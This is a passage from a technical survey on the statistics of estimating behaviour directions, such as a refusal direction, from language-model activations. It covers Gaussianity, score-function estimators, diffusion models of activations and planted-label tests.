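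If a label depends on h through a single projection, its average gradient is a multiple of β for any distribution of h. For such a label, a cosine of 0.44 between the least-squares direction and the average gradient would mean that least squares is 64 degrees from β. A layer's output, unlike such a label, depends on many directions, so its least-squares and average-gradient rows can disagree while both stay in the correct subspace. For example, let y = s₁³ + s₂, where s₁ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and s₂ is an independent standard normal. Least squares gives (1, 1) and the average gradient is (3, 1). Their cosine is 0.89, although both lie in the span of the two relevant directions.

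The cosine also weights every direction equally, even if the activations barely vary along it. In the first part of Oskin's network, the activations had 768 dimensions, but their variance was spread about as widely as it would be over 25 dimensions with equal variance. Disagreement along the many low-variance directions lowers the cosine but has little effect on predictions.

Attention complicates the comparison further, because a layer's output at one token depends on the activations at other tokens. If the synthetic activations are independent across tokens, they lack both the real dependence between tokens and the real distribution's shape, and both differences contribute to the gap.

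The models are also small, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. They share one architecture and one training corpus, and only five of the nine training runs produced a usable model. The result is good evidence that non-Gaussian activations can greatly affect least squares, but it can't be used to estimate the error in a refusal direction for a model with billions of parameters.

### Histograms and normality tests in larger models

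For larger models, much of the evidence comes from compression research, which relies on knowing how individual activation values are distributed. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted these values for three blocks of Llama-3-8B in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*. The values entering the attention and feed-forward layers had a single peak near zero and a roughly Gaussian shape. Values inside those layers had a sharper peak and heavier tails.

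*Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) found similar single-peaked shapes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. They used a Gaussian approximation to predict which stored tokens would receive attention from later text, and discarded the rest to save memory. This worked well, but the method needs only a rough ranking of tokens. In both papers, the evidence for a Gaussian shape is a visual comparison of histograms with fitted curves.

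Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, reached a less favourable conclusion after running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on LLaMA-3-8B. This test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a normal distribution. Singh reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed but lists six that passed, which adds up to 33. Most layers failed under either count. The values in layer 23 had two peaks.

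These findings conflict less than they seem to. The test fails smaller gaps as the sample grows, so a distribution can look Gaussian in a plot and still fail decisively. For independent values and a normal curve fixed in advance, a gap of about 1.36/√n is enough to fail at the 5% level, which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 values and 0.14 points for a million.

Pooling values from different coordinates can also create heavy tails that no single coordinate has. Suppose h is exactly Gaussian with mean zero, but 1% of its coordinates have ten times the standard deviation of the others. Excess kurtosis, the usual measure of heavy tails, is the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3, and it is zero for a normal distribution. The pooled values have an excess kurtosis of about 74, even though every assumption of the Gaussian theory holds.

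### Why these tests do not test ellipticity

Even a perfect normality test of each coordinate cannot show whether the linearity condition holds, because that condition concerns how projections relate to one another. For example, let x₁ be standard normal, and let x₂ equal x₁ when x₁ is between −1.54 and 1.54, and −x₁ otherwise. Both variables are then exactly standard normal and would pass any normality test, and with this cutoff they are uncorrelated, but x₂ is a nonlinear function of x₁.

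Now suppose the model refuses when x₁ exceeds 2. In every refusal, x₂ = −x₁, so the two coordinates have equal and opposite covariances with the label. Least squares gives a direction 45 degrees from x₁, and more data doesn't reduce this error.

Conversely, least squares can work on data that fail a normality test. Multiplying every vector from a Gaussian distribution by 1 or 3, chosen at random, gives each coordinate an excess kurtosis of 1.9, enough to fail the test on a large sample. But the distribution is still elliptical, so least squares finds the direction for any β, provided the link has a nonzero covariance with the projection.

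The results of testing each coordinate for Gaussianity also depend on the choice of axes. A random rotation of the activations typically makes each coordinate look more Gaussian, but it doesn't change the error of least squares, because the estimate and β rotate together and the angle between them stays the same.

If a distribution is elliptical, all its projections have the same shape once rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Clear differences in shape between coordinates, tested separately, are therefore evidence against ellipticity, but matching shapes are not evidence for it, as the example of x₁ and x₂ shows.

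### Massive activations and heavy tails

Some coordinates take values thousands of times larger than the median, known as massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarises earlier findings on them. They occur in the same few coordinates for almost any input, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. They change little from layer to layer and act like a constant added to the stream. Setting just the largest few to zero makes a model's performance collapse.

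The effect of extreme first-token activations on an estimate depends on which tokens the researcher includes. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a first token, and one of its coordinates lies 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, with both the mean and standard deviation measured over ordinary tokens. First tokens then account for 99.9% of that coordinate's variance, so the least-squares slope along it mostly reflects the difference between first tokens and all others, not how the label changes among ordinary tokens.

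Using only last-token activations avoids most of this problem. If every prompt ends with the same template token, a massive activation there is nearly constant across prompts, so it adds little variance and subtracting the mean removes it.

Dropping the first token isn't always enough, though. In Vemula's standard model with 290 million parameters, the most prominent coordinate was about as large at the first token as elsewhere. Vemula also tried to remove massive activations by giving models a separate channel for their final answer, but the activations reappeared in that channel.

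The residual stream helps preserve heavy tails. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam et al., 2026) analyses this in a simplified setting with independent coordinates. If a layer replaces each coordinate with a dense mixture of all d coordinates, the excess kurtosis shrinks by a factor of about d, for the same reason that averages tend to be Gaussian. If the layer instead adds the mixture to the existing coordinate, the sum still contains the old value and its heavy tails.

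For example, Vemula measured an excess kurtosis of 81 for the activations of a standard model with 160 million parameters. Summing 4,096 independent coordinates of this kind with equal weights would lower the excess kurtosis to 0.02, while adding an independent Gaussian term with a tenth of the coordinate's variance would lower it only to 67.

Repeated additions would still make the tails lighter. After 20 additions, each with a tenth of the variance at that point, the excess kurtosis would be below 2. The theory therefore explains how heavy tails can persist, but not why they grow. They did grow during training in Ji and colleagues' standard models, and that growth must come from what the layers learn to add. A different optimiser slowed the growth but didn't stop it. Removing the residual connections, along with other changes to training, kept the excess kurtosis close to zero but lowered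 average accuracy on eight benchmarks from about 45% to 43.5%.

All these measurements concern individual coordinates, so they can't show how far the joint distribution is from elliptical. They are still a reason for caution, because a few extreme activations can dominate any average of products, including Σ and the covariance with the label. Second-moment estimators are even more sensitive to extreme activations, since they average the label times squares of the activations.

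### Activations of nearly constant length

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the lengths of activation vectors in seven models, using 40 prompts for each. The standard deviation of the length was only 2.3–3.6% of its mean. This relative spread is 2.3 to 3.2 times what independent Gaussian coordinates would give, but it shrank as d increased at about the rate theory predicts for such coordinates.

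A nearly constant length is neither necessary nor sufficient for an elliptical distribution. Vectors whose coordinates are independently −1 or 1 all have the same length, but their distribution is not elliptical because they lie on the corners of a cube. The Gaussian vectors multiplied by 1 or 3 have an elliptical distribution even though their lengths are very different.

The constant length also seems to come mostly from the average activation. On these prompts, Guda found that after removing the component along the predicted token's direction, activations varied between prompts as if only about four dimensions were equally active. If that variation were Gaussian, an activation's distance from the average would vary by about 36%. The total length varies by only 3%, which means that a large shared vector hides most of this variation.

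Guda also reports an average absolute excess kurtosis of about 0.6 for the squared length. With 40 prompts, this is hard to distinguish from zero, since 40 draws from an exact normal distribution typically give about 0.5.

A test of ellipticity should use each activation's distance from the average after whitening, but forty prompts are too few to estimate this distance in 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, whitening with the sample covariance generally puts every example at exactly the same distance from the average, whatever the true distribution.

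### Directions with almost no variance

Every estimator that uses Σ⁻¹ also assumes that Σ has an inverse. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) prove in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* that Σ is exactly singular, and so has no inverse, for activations taken after LayerNorm, one of the two common normalisation steps. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate, rescales the result, then multiplies coordinate i by a learned number γᵢ and adds a learned constant. The coordinates sum to zero before the multiplication, so dividing each output coordinate by its γᵢ and adding the results gives the same total for every input.

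The covariance is thus zero along the vector with entries 1/γᵢ, provided no γᵢ is zero. A researcher can read this direction from the model's weights and remove it before inverting Σ. RMSNorm, the other common normalisation step, doesn't subtract the average, and Shirodkar and Narayanan prove that it has no such universal direction. They checked the prediction on nine LayerNorm models and five RMSNorm models. In randomly initialised versions of all nine LayerNorm models, the direction of least variance had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 with the predicted direction.

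Training creates further directions with almost no variance, and these can't be identified from the normalisation weights. The raw residual stream, before normalisation, doesn't have the exact defect, but it can still be hard to whiten. In 13 of the 14 models, its smallest singular value, which measures the size of the activations along their weakest direction, never fell below its level at the input embeddings. However, Singh found that overall variance in LLaMA-3-8B grew 6,548-fold between early and late layers. If variance along the weakest directions doesn't grow at a similar rate, Σ becomes much harder to invert with depth.

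Such directions don't violate the linearity condition, because a Gaussian distribution can have them too. But they make it easy to confuse an ill-conditioned covariance with a distributional error, which is why Oskin's synthetic control is useful.

### Interpretable directions are less Gaussian than random ones

The linearity condition has to hold for the directions that matter to behaviour, so the most relevant measurements compare meaningful directions with random ones. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) makes this comparison for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. Independent component analysis (ICA) whitens the activations, then searches for a rotation that makes each coordinate as non-Gaussian as possible. Liu and Han expected this to find interpretable directions, because if a direction responds only to certain words or contexts, activations along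 it are usually near zero and occasionally large.

The ICA directions were the most non-Gaussian, followed by directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Random directions were the closest to Gaussian. The autoencoder result is more informative than the ICA result, because ICA selects for non-Gaussian directions and the autoencoders were not trained to find them.

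This is evidence against ellipticity, which would make every projection the same shape after rescaling. Liu and Han did first divide each activation by its length, a nonlinear step that can distort an elliptical distribution. But it is hard to see why this step alone would make the directions found by a separately trained autoencoder stand out.

Dividing activations by their length also helped ICA converge. Under a strict convergence test on GPT-2 Small, ICA succeeded on 8 of 12 layers with the normalised activations, compared with 2 with the raw ones. Rescaling could also help Stein-based estimators by limiting the influence of extreme activations. β then applies to the rescaled activation, which changes the question slightly but may be reasonable, since each layer also normalises the stream before using it.

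Liu and Han also found that less Gaussian directions tended to need less context to activate, which makes them easier to explain from examples. The directions that researchers can name may therefore be among the least Gaussian.

A label that depends on a single independent source causes no problem, even if the projection onto that source is non-Gaussian. But ICA returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find, whether or not they are independent. For example, two features that respond to different parts of computer code would both be near zero in ordinary prose, so knowing that one is active would raise the expected value of the other, probably nonlinearly. Measuring the distribution of each feature separately can't reveal this dependence.

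### A planted-label test

A researcher could measure the error directly by keeping real activations and inventing the labels, so that the correct direction is known. The test would have five steps:

1. Collect activations at one layer and token position, one per prompt, and estimate their mean and covariance. This takes many more activations than dimensions.
2. Choose a direction β, and rescale the projection of each activation onto it to have mean 0 and variance 1. Call the result t.
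3. Generate labels from t through a chosen link, with noise if desired.
4. Give the estimator the activations and labels, but not β or the link, and compare its answer with β.
5. Repeat the test on a Gaussian copy, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, using the same β, link, noise level, sample size and regularisation.

The sample can be much larger than a typical refusal dataset, because labeling it doesn't require the model to answer the prompts or a judge to grade the answers. It should contain the same mix of prompts as the intended application.

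The bias depends on the link, so several links are needed. The table gives examples for d = 4096 and 64,000 prompts. The last column contains predictions for the Gaussian copy, calculated from the earlier error formula for least squares, rather than experimental results.

| Planted link | What it imitates | Predicted angle in whitened coordinates, Gaussian copy |
|---|---|---|
| Step from 0 to 1 at t = 0 | A behaviour shown on half of prompts | 11° |
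| Step from 0 to 1 at t = 2 | A behaviour shown on 2.3% of prompts | 34° |
| Chance of 1 jumps from 0 to one third at t = 0 | A refusal rate that levels off early | 34° |
| t² | A response at both extremes | About 90°, since least squares fails |

The researcher can also use these predictions to check the code before using real activations. If unregularised least squares gives 30 degrees instead of 11 on the Gaussian copy in the first row, something is wrong. For the squared link, the researcher would run principal Hessian directions or compare the spread within slices.

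The real and Gaussian runs have the same number of examples and dimensions, the same covariance and the same penalty, so the difference between their results isolates the effect of the distribution's shape. For example, if an estimate is 40 degrees from β on real activations and 38 degrees on the Gaussian copy, non-Gaussianity isn't the main problem. Repeating the test with larger samples would separate bias from the extra noise that heavy tails cause.

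The comparison would still mix two distributional effects. The projection t may be non-Gaussian, which changes the signal strength, and the other coordinates may depend nonlinearly on t, which violates the linearity condition. Setting each cutoff to give the same share of positive labels in both runs would remove part of the first effect.

A third dataset could separate the two more fully. It would keep each real value of t, and therefore the same labels, but replace the components orthogonal to β in whitened coordinates with independent Gaussian noise. The linearity condition would then hold exactly. If least squares does well on this dataset but poorly on the real activations, even with very large samples, the relation between t and the other coordinates is causing the error.

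### Scoring the estimates and choosing β

The test should report two scores, because each can miss a different failure. One is the correlation between the estimated and true projections on new activations, which measures how well the estimate recovers the planted signal. The other is the cosine between the estimate and β in the original coordinates.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01, β is (1, 0), and the estimate is (1, 3). The estimate points 72 degrees from β, but projections onto the two directions have a correlation of 0.96 because the second coordinate hardly varies. The cosine between the directions, 0.32, therefore understates how well the estimate predicts the projection onto β.

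Now suppose the variances are 100 and 1, β is (1, 1), and the estimate is (1, 0). The correlation is 0.995, although the estimate omits one of the two coordinates. Here the cosine, 0.71, shows the error. The error matters if the researcher plans to use the direction for anything other than prediction on similar prompts.

The choice of β matters as much as the score. Random directions are a useful baseline but not enough alone, because most of them probably come close to satisfying the assumption being tested. The test should draw random directions in both the original coordinates, where they mostly pick up the few directions with large variance, and whitened coordinates, where every direction has an equal chance to contribute.

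Probe directions for real concepts, such as refusal or truth, are closer to the intended use. Fitting them on separate prompts keeps chance patterns in the test data from influencing β. Probe directions may still make the estimator look better than it is, because the linearity condition can hold for a Fisher probe's direction when prompts form two clusters. A planted β equal to that direction could pass the test even if the direction the model uses would fail.

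Dictionary features avoid this circularity because sparse autoencoders and ICA find them without behaviour labels. These features also provide the strongly non-Gaussian directions that random draws miss. Each feature has one direction for reading its strength from an activation and another for writing it back, and the two usually differ. β should be the reading direction, since the label depends on a projection of h. The test should also include unequal combinations of two or three features, like 2s₁ + s₂ in the earlier example of skewed sources.

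## Replacing the Gaussian assumption with an estimated score function

The proof of Stein's lemma uses the Gaussian distribution at only one step, where the gradient of the density equals −Σ⁻¹h times the density. The same proof works for other smooth densities if we replace Σ⁻¹h with the score function:

s(h) = −∇ log p(h) = −∇p(h)/p(h)

The score function is s(x) = −∇ log p(x), where p is the density of the activations. It points away from regions where activations are common, though many authors define it without the minus sign. Estimators built on the score don't need elliptical inputs or the linearity condition, but the researcher has to know or estimate s.

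### The generalised identity

Let f(h) = g(Bᵀh) be the expected label. Since p times sᵢ equals −∂p/∂hᵢ, integration by parts gives

E[f(h) sᵢ(h)] = −∫ f(h) ∂p/∂hᵢ dh = ∫ p(h) ∂f/∂hᵢ dh = E[∂f/∂hᵢ]

This drops a boundary term, which is zero if f times p shrinks to zero at the edge of the distribution. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is B∇g. Random variation of the label around its expected value averages out, so

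E[y s(h)] = B E[∇g(Bᵀh)]

The average of the label times the score therefore lies in the span of B. With one index direction β, this average is β times the average slope of g.

If h is Gaussian with mean μ, the score is Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and the left side becomes Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), the least-squares direction from before.

Integrating by parts twice gives the second-order version, which Yang and colleagues use for links with zero average slope:

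E[y (s(h)s(h)ᵀ − ∇s(h))] = B E[∇²g(Bᵀh)] Bᵀ

Here ∇s is the Jacobian of the score. For a Gaussian, ∇s = Σ⁻¹, and the left side reduces to the matrix for principal Hessian directions.

*High-dimensional Index Volatility Models via Stein's Identity* (Na and Kolar, 2018) lists the conditions for the first-order identity. The density must be positive inside its support and fall to zero at the boundary, and both averages must exist. The exponential sources in the earlier example violate the boundary condition because their density is highest at its left edge. Their score is 1 everywhere, so the estimate gives s₁ and s₂ equal weights when the true ratio is 2. The resulting error is 18 degrees at every threshold, which is worse than least squares in all four rows of that table.

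### Two earlier failures that the score repairs

In the 18-degree example, the second feature was x₂ = x₁² − 1 + e, where e is independent noise, and the model refused when x₁ exceeded 1. The score of this distribution is

s₁ = x₁ − 2x₁e, s₂ = e

The label depends only on x₁, so its average product with e is zero. The estimate is then (0.242, 0), which points exactly along x₁.

The second failure involved two clusters of prompts with centres at μ = (2, 2) and −μ, where least squares was 31 degrees off. The score there is

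s(h) = h − μ tanh(μᵀh)

For most prompts the tanh is close to 1 or −1, so the score subtracts the centre of the nearer cluster. Making this correction previously required knowing which cluster each prompt came from.

Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. In the cluster example, the average slope is only 0.054 because few prompts lie near the refusal boundary, but the variance of the label is the full 0.25. The error factor is about 86, so reaching a relative squared error of 0.1 at d = 4096 takes 3.5 million prompts. Subtracting each cluster's average label as well would reduce this to the earlier 312,000.

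By the Cramér–Rao inequality, the score's variance along any direction is at least that of Σ⁻¹h, the quantity it replaces. In the curved example, s₂ has variance 1, while the second entry of Σ⁻¹h has variance 1/3. With few labels, a biased least-squares estimate may therefore be closer to β than an unbiased one based on the score.

### Slices, spread and heavy tails

Babichev and Bach (2018), in *Slice inverse regression with score functions*, combine the score with slicing. The probability that a label falls in a given slice depends on h only through Bᵀh, so the identity applies to that probability too. The average score within each slice therefore lies in the span of B, even without the linearity condition. They prove that slicing improves on the unsliced version in the limit of infinite data. For example, slicing can recover β for the earlier link t³ − 3t. They also prove that their estimators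 converge to the right subspace given the exact score, and propose learning the score either before the subspace or together with it.

Na and Kolar look for directions that control the spread of the label. They estimate the average label, subtract it, and apply the identity to the squared residuals. For the earlier refusal score, y = β₁ᵀh + exp(β₂ᵀh) · ε, the expected squared residual is proportional to exp(2β₂ᵀh), so the method recovers β₂. The method requires a good estimate of the average label.

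*High-dimensional Varying Index Coefficient Models via Stein's Identity* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lets the effect of a direction depend on a second variable that is independent of h. Suppose a researcher chooses the sampling temperature at random for each prompt and rescales it to mean 0 and variance 1. If the expected label is linear in the temperature, averaging the product of the label, the rescaled temperature and the score gives the direction whose effect changes with temperature.

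Scores can have heavy tails even when the inputs don't. Yang and colleagues give the example of a Gamma distribution with shape 5 and scale 0.2, whose values cluster around 1. Its score is 5 − 4/h, which becomes very negative when h is close to zero, and a few such values can dominate an average. They therefore clip the labels and the score entries at a cutoff before multiplying them. The cutoff has to be low enough to limit extreme values but high enough to avoid adding too much bias.

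With clipping and a sparsity penalty, their first-order estimate has an error of order √(m log d / n), where m is the number of nonzero entries in β. This matches the best possible rate for Gaussian inputs. The result requires the label and the score to have finite fourth moments, and the second-order version requires finite sixth moments. The Gamma example meets the first requirement but not the second.

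These guarantees assume that the researcher knows the score exactly and that the coordinates of h are independent with the same distribution. Neither assumption holds for activations. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the score by fitting a density, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to unlabelled data.

### Estimating the score and using several labels

Tian (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma*, estimates the score from data and uses several labels per example. With q labels in a vector y, the identity becomes

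E[s(h) yᵀ] = B M₁

Each column of M₁ is the average gradient of one label's link. If these columns span all r dimensions, the leading r left singular vectors of the matrix on the left span the same subspace as B. First moments can then recover several directions without the Jacobian of the score. For refusal, the labels could be separate scores for declining, apologising, warning and offering an alternative. The method misses a direction if every link has zero average slope along that direction. It can also fail when the links are too similar.

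Tian tests two score estimators, a kernel method and a neural network. The kernel method is restricted to gradient fields, since a score is the gradient of the log density. The simulations have 100 inputs, ten labels, three index directions and noise at least comparable to the signal. The kernel method used up to 3,500 unlabelled examples and the network used 10,000. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true subspaces over 100 repetitions. A distance of zero is a perfect match, and a random three-dimensional subspace would give a distance of about 2.27.

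| Inputs | Labelled examples | Sliced inverse regression | Kernel score, labelled data only | Kernel score, labelled and unlabelled data | Neural score, unlabelled data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 50 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.90 |
| Independent Gaussian | 500 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Independent log-normal | 50 | 2.21 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 2.17 |
| Independent log-normal | 500 | 1.72 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.92 |

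If the error were spread equally over the three directions, 0.73 would correspond to 24 degrees, 1.16 to 39 degrees and 1.72 to 60 degrees. The kernel score helps most on the log-normal inputs, which are heavily skewed and violate the linearity condition.

The comparison doesn't include a plain least-squares fit to all ten labels followed by the same singular value decomposition. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the score and how much from pooling the labels. With Gaussian inputs the exact score is h, so pooling may explain much of the gain there.

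Unlabelled data helped the kernel method only when the inputs were skewed and labels were scarce. Tian suggests that extra data can make the kernel estimate less accurate at the labelled points. Another possible reason is that a correction fitted to the labelled sample also removes some of that sample's chance correlations, as least squares does. But the neural network needed unlabelled data. With 50 labelled Gaussian examples, its distance was 2.26 when it learned the score from those examples alone, about the same as for a random subspace, and 1.90 when it learned the score from unlabelled data.

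Choosing the number of directions was also harder with skewed inputs. With three true directions and log-normal inputs, the kernel method trained on labelled data alone misestimated the number by two on average.

Tian then applied the methods to 1,213 mouse neurons, predicting 16 electrical properties from the activity of 100 genes. Because the true subspace is unknown, Tian measured prediction error on new neurons, with each property scaled to variance 1. With about 485 labelled neurons, the error was 0.584 for the kernel score, 0.619 for sliced inverse regression and 0.647 for an ordinary neural network. Adding unlabelled neurons made almost no difference to the kernel method. With about 73 labelled neurons, the ordinary network had the lowest error, 0.663, compared with 0.679 for the best score-based method.

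### A diffusion model of activations

Language models provide far more unlabelled data than these experiments had. Kernel methods are too slow to use samples that large, but neural networks can.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such networks on one billion residual-stream activations from web text. Their Generative Latent Prior is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data and can generate new samples from pure noise. They trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on activations from a Llama model with 2,048 coordinates per activation, and one with 3.4 billion parameters on activations from Llama-8B, which has 4,096. All activations came from the middle layer. The longest run took 5.6 days on a single GPU.

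One check of the samples used the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated and 50,000 real activations. For Llama-8B it was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations and 6.91 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. This distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations would score as well as real data. The distance therefore provides no evidence that the model has learned the non-Gaussian structure that matters here.

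In a more informative check, Luo and colleagues mixed real activations with an equal weight of noise, removed the noise with the diffusion model and put the results back into Llama-8B. Llama's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder. The denoised activations therefore kept much of what Llama uses, though this check doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimated score.

A more direct test would compare the diffusion model with the best linear denoiser, which is equivalent to using a Gaussian score. If the diffusion model doesn't predict the noise better, its score is unlikely to improve on Σ⁻¹h. A correct score also satisfies E[s(h)] = 0 and E[s(h)hᵀ] = I, which can both be checked without labels. These conditions follow from applying the generalised identity to a constant and to each coordinate of h.

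Luo and colleagues use their model for steering and probing. Nobody appears to have combined it, or any similar model of activations, with a Stein-based estimator.

### From predicted velocity to a score

The combination would need little new machinery. Luo and colleagues first standardise each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. Call the result z₀. They then mix it with standard Gaussian noise ε:

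z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The network takes z_t and the noise level t, which runs from 0 to 1, and predicts the velocity ε − z₀. Its ideal prediction, u, is the average velocity given z_t. Rearranging the mixing formula gives ε = z_t + (1 − t)(ε − z₀), so the average noise given z_t is z_t + (1 − t)u.

For Gaussian noise of size t, the score of the noised activations is the average noise divided by t. With the sign convention used here,

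s_t(z_t) = ((1 − t)u + z_t)/t

The more common convention, ∇ log p, puts a minus sign in front. A researcher would add noise to each labelled activation, compute s_t, multiply it by the label and average over prompts. They would then divide each entry of the result by that coordinate's standard deviation to convert the result to the original units.

### How the noise changes the answer

This is the score of the noised activations, but the label came from the original ones. Even if the label depends on only one projection of z₀, its average given z_t may depend on a different projection of z_t, or on several.

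The Gaussian case shows how. If R is the covariance of the standardised activations, the estimate is proportional to

(R + γI)⁻¹ Cov(z₀, y), with γ = t²/(1 − t)²

This is ridge regression, with the noise level setting the penalty. The table applies it to the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.8. The last column shows how much the formula for s_t magnifies an error in the predicted velocity.

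| Noise level t | Equivalent ridge penalty γ | Angle between the estimate and β | Velocity error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 15° | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 1.5° | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01° | 99 |

A low noise level t keeps the estimate close to β but magnifies the network's errors. Some penalty is useful with few labels, so the best t probably depends on the number of prompts.

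Non-Gaussian activations add another problem. In the curved example, noise hides the exact value of x₁, and x₂ then provides information about the size of x₁, so the average label given the noised activation depends on both features. As t approaches 1, the estimate approaches the plain covariance with the label, which is 30 degrees off in standardised coordinates. Running the language model on the noised activation would avoid this mismatch, because the label would then respond to the noise.

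### When the activations have no density

The identity also assumes that the activations have a density p. Activations after normalisation lie on a curved surface, and after LayerNorm they also lie in a hyperplane, so they have no density in the full space. Strictly, raw activations have no density either, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length.

Adding noise always creates a density, but its score becomes large in directions where the original data don't vary. All variation in such a direction is noise, so the score there is ε/t, which has a variance of 100 at t = 0.1. The noise is independent of the label, so this adds random error but no bias. Averaging the score over about 100 noise draws per prompt would reduce the variance to 1, and each draw needs only a pass through the diffusion model.

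### Matching the prompts

The score must describe the same distribution as the labelled prompts. Luo and colleagues used web text and nearly all token positions, whereas a refusal study might use the last token of a chat prompt. If both distributions were Gaussian, with covariances Σ_web and Σ_prompt, the low-noise estimate from centred labels would be proportional to Σ_web⁻¹Σ_promptβ, which generally isn't parallel to β.

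Their model transferred fairly well from the base version of Llama-8B to the chat version, with the loss increase in the replacement test rising from 0.05 to 0.09. But that test used ordinary web text for both versions. For refusal, a researcher would probably need to train the model further on unlabelled chat prompts with the same mix of harmful and harmless requests.

### Score errors in thousands of dimensions

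When the score is learned from separate data, Tian's bound on the subspace error has two main parts. One shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. The other is proportional to the root-mean-square error of the whole score vector, and more labels don't reduce it.

The bias from errors in the estimated score can be very large in high dimensions. If each of 4,096 score entries has a typical error of 0.05, the whole vector has an error of 0.05 × 64 = 3.2. A balanced yes/no label has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bias could be as large as 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6, compared with a signal of only 0.40 from a perfect step in whitened coordinates.

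This is the worst case, where all the errors align and vary with the label. If they are instead uncorrelated across entries, the bias is at most 0.025, which rotates the estimate by less than 4 degrees. Score estimates with the same average accuracy could therefore give a nearly correct direction or a useless one, depending on whether their errors are related to the behaviour, and training loss alone can't distinguish these cases.

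The planted-label test can compare least squares, ridge regression and the score estimator on the same data. On the Gaussian copy of the data, with the diffusion model retrained on Gaussian data, the score estimator should agree with ridge regression at the penalty in the table. If it doesn't, the learned score is inaccurate even in the easiest case.

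## Estimating the subspace from gradients

The score-based estimators average the gradient of the expected label, and positive and negative slopes can cancel in that average. Another approach estimates the gradient at each activation and combines the gradients so that they can't cancel. It requires no assumption about the shape of the activations' distribution, but gradients are hard to estimate from labelled examples when d is in the thousands. A researcher who can run the language model on altered activations has better options.

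### Why squared gradients cannot cancel

As before, the expected label f(h) = g(Bᵀh) has gradient B∇g, which lies in the span of B. The expected gradient outer product is the average of the gradient times its own transpose:

M = E[∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ] = B E[∇g ∇gᵀ] Bᵀ

With one index direction, M is E[g′(βᵀh)²] ββᵀ. The multiplier is an average of squares, so it is zero only if the link g is flat. When βᵀh is standard normal, the multiplier is 4 for g(t) = t² and 18 for g(t) = t³ − 3t, although both links have an average slope of zero.

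The same reasoning covers several directions. For any vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of f along v. If it is zero for some nonzero v in the span of B, then f never changes along v, and fewer directions than those in B would be enough. The columns of M therefore span the whole central mean subspace. The argument needs a differentiable f and activations that fill an open convex region, but not the linearity condition. In the earlier 18-degree example, if the chance of refusal rose smoothly with x₁, every gradient would point along x₁, however x₂ depended on x₁.

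M misses directions that affect only the spread of the label, because the average label doesn't change along them. It also fails for a hard threshold, where the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

### The price of estimating gradients

The outer-product-of-gradients method fits a linear function around each labelled activation, giving nearby examples more weight. The slopes of each fit estimate the gradient at that activation, and averaging the outer products of these gradient estimates gives an estimate of M.

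In high dimensions, examples have no close neighbours. If h is whitened and Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, about 99% of pairs are between 88 and 93 units apart. Each local fit also needs more than 4,096 examples to determine its slopes. A neighbourhood that large contains activations from across the whole distribution, so every local fit resembles a single global least-squares fit. For an even link, positive and negative slopes then cancel within each fit, and taking outer products afterwards cannot recover them.

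*Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the guarantees for gradient-based methods. Without further assumptions about the inputs, their guaranteed convergence rate slows as the number of index directions grows, whereas sliced inverse regression has an error of order n^(−1/2) when its conditions hold. The same slower rate applies to minimum average variance estimation (MAVE), which searches directly for the projection that gives the best local fits.

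Yuan and colleagues propose averaging the gradient over a Gaussian cloud around each point. For a cloud with centre θ and width σ, and a standard normal vector e, Stein's lemma gives

E[∇f(θ + σe)] = E[f(θ + σe) e] / σ

The right side contains no derivatives. The activations aren't drawn from this cloud, so the method weights each example by the cloud's density divided by the activations' density. It then averages the outer products over many centres. Yuan and colleagues prove that the result still spans the central mean subspace and that the error shrinks as C·n^(−1/2) for a general class of smooth links.

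This requires the density of the activations, which is at least as hard to estimate as the score. The weights also become extremely uneven in high dimensions. For whitened Gaussian activations with d = 4096, a cloud centred on the mean with 90% of the data's variance reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 870 million. The constant C also grows with d, at a rate of d^q for Gaussian inputs and a polynomial link of degree q. The bound for a squared link therefore requires around d⁴ examples, while principal Hessian directions needs only about d examples.

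### Networks with a narrow first layer

A neural network can learn the subspace and the link together. Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, begin the network with a matrix of r orthonormal columns, so that later layers receive only r projections of the input. They prove that, in a deep and wide enough network, minimizing expected squared error makes the first layer span the central mean subspace. Any other subspace would lose variation in the expected label that later layers couldn't restore. The proof assumes that the link is reasonably smooth, but it doesn't require elliptical inputs.

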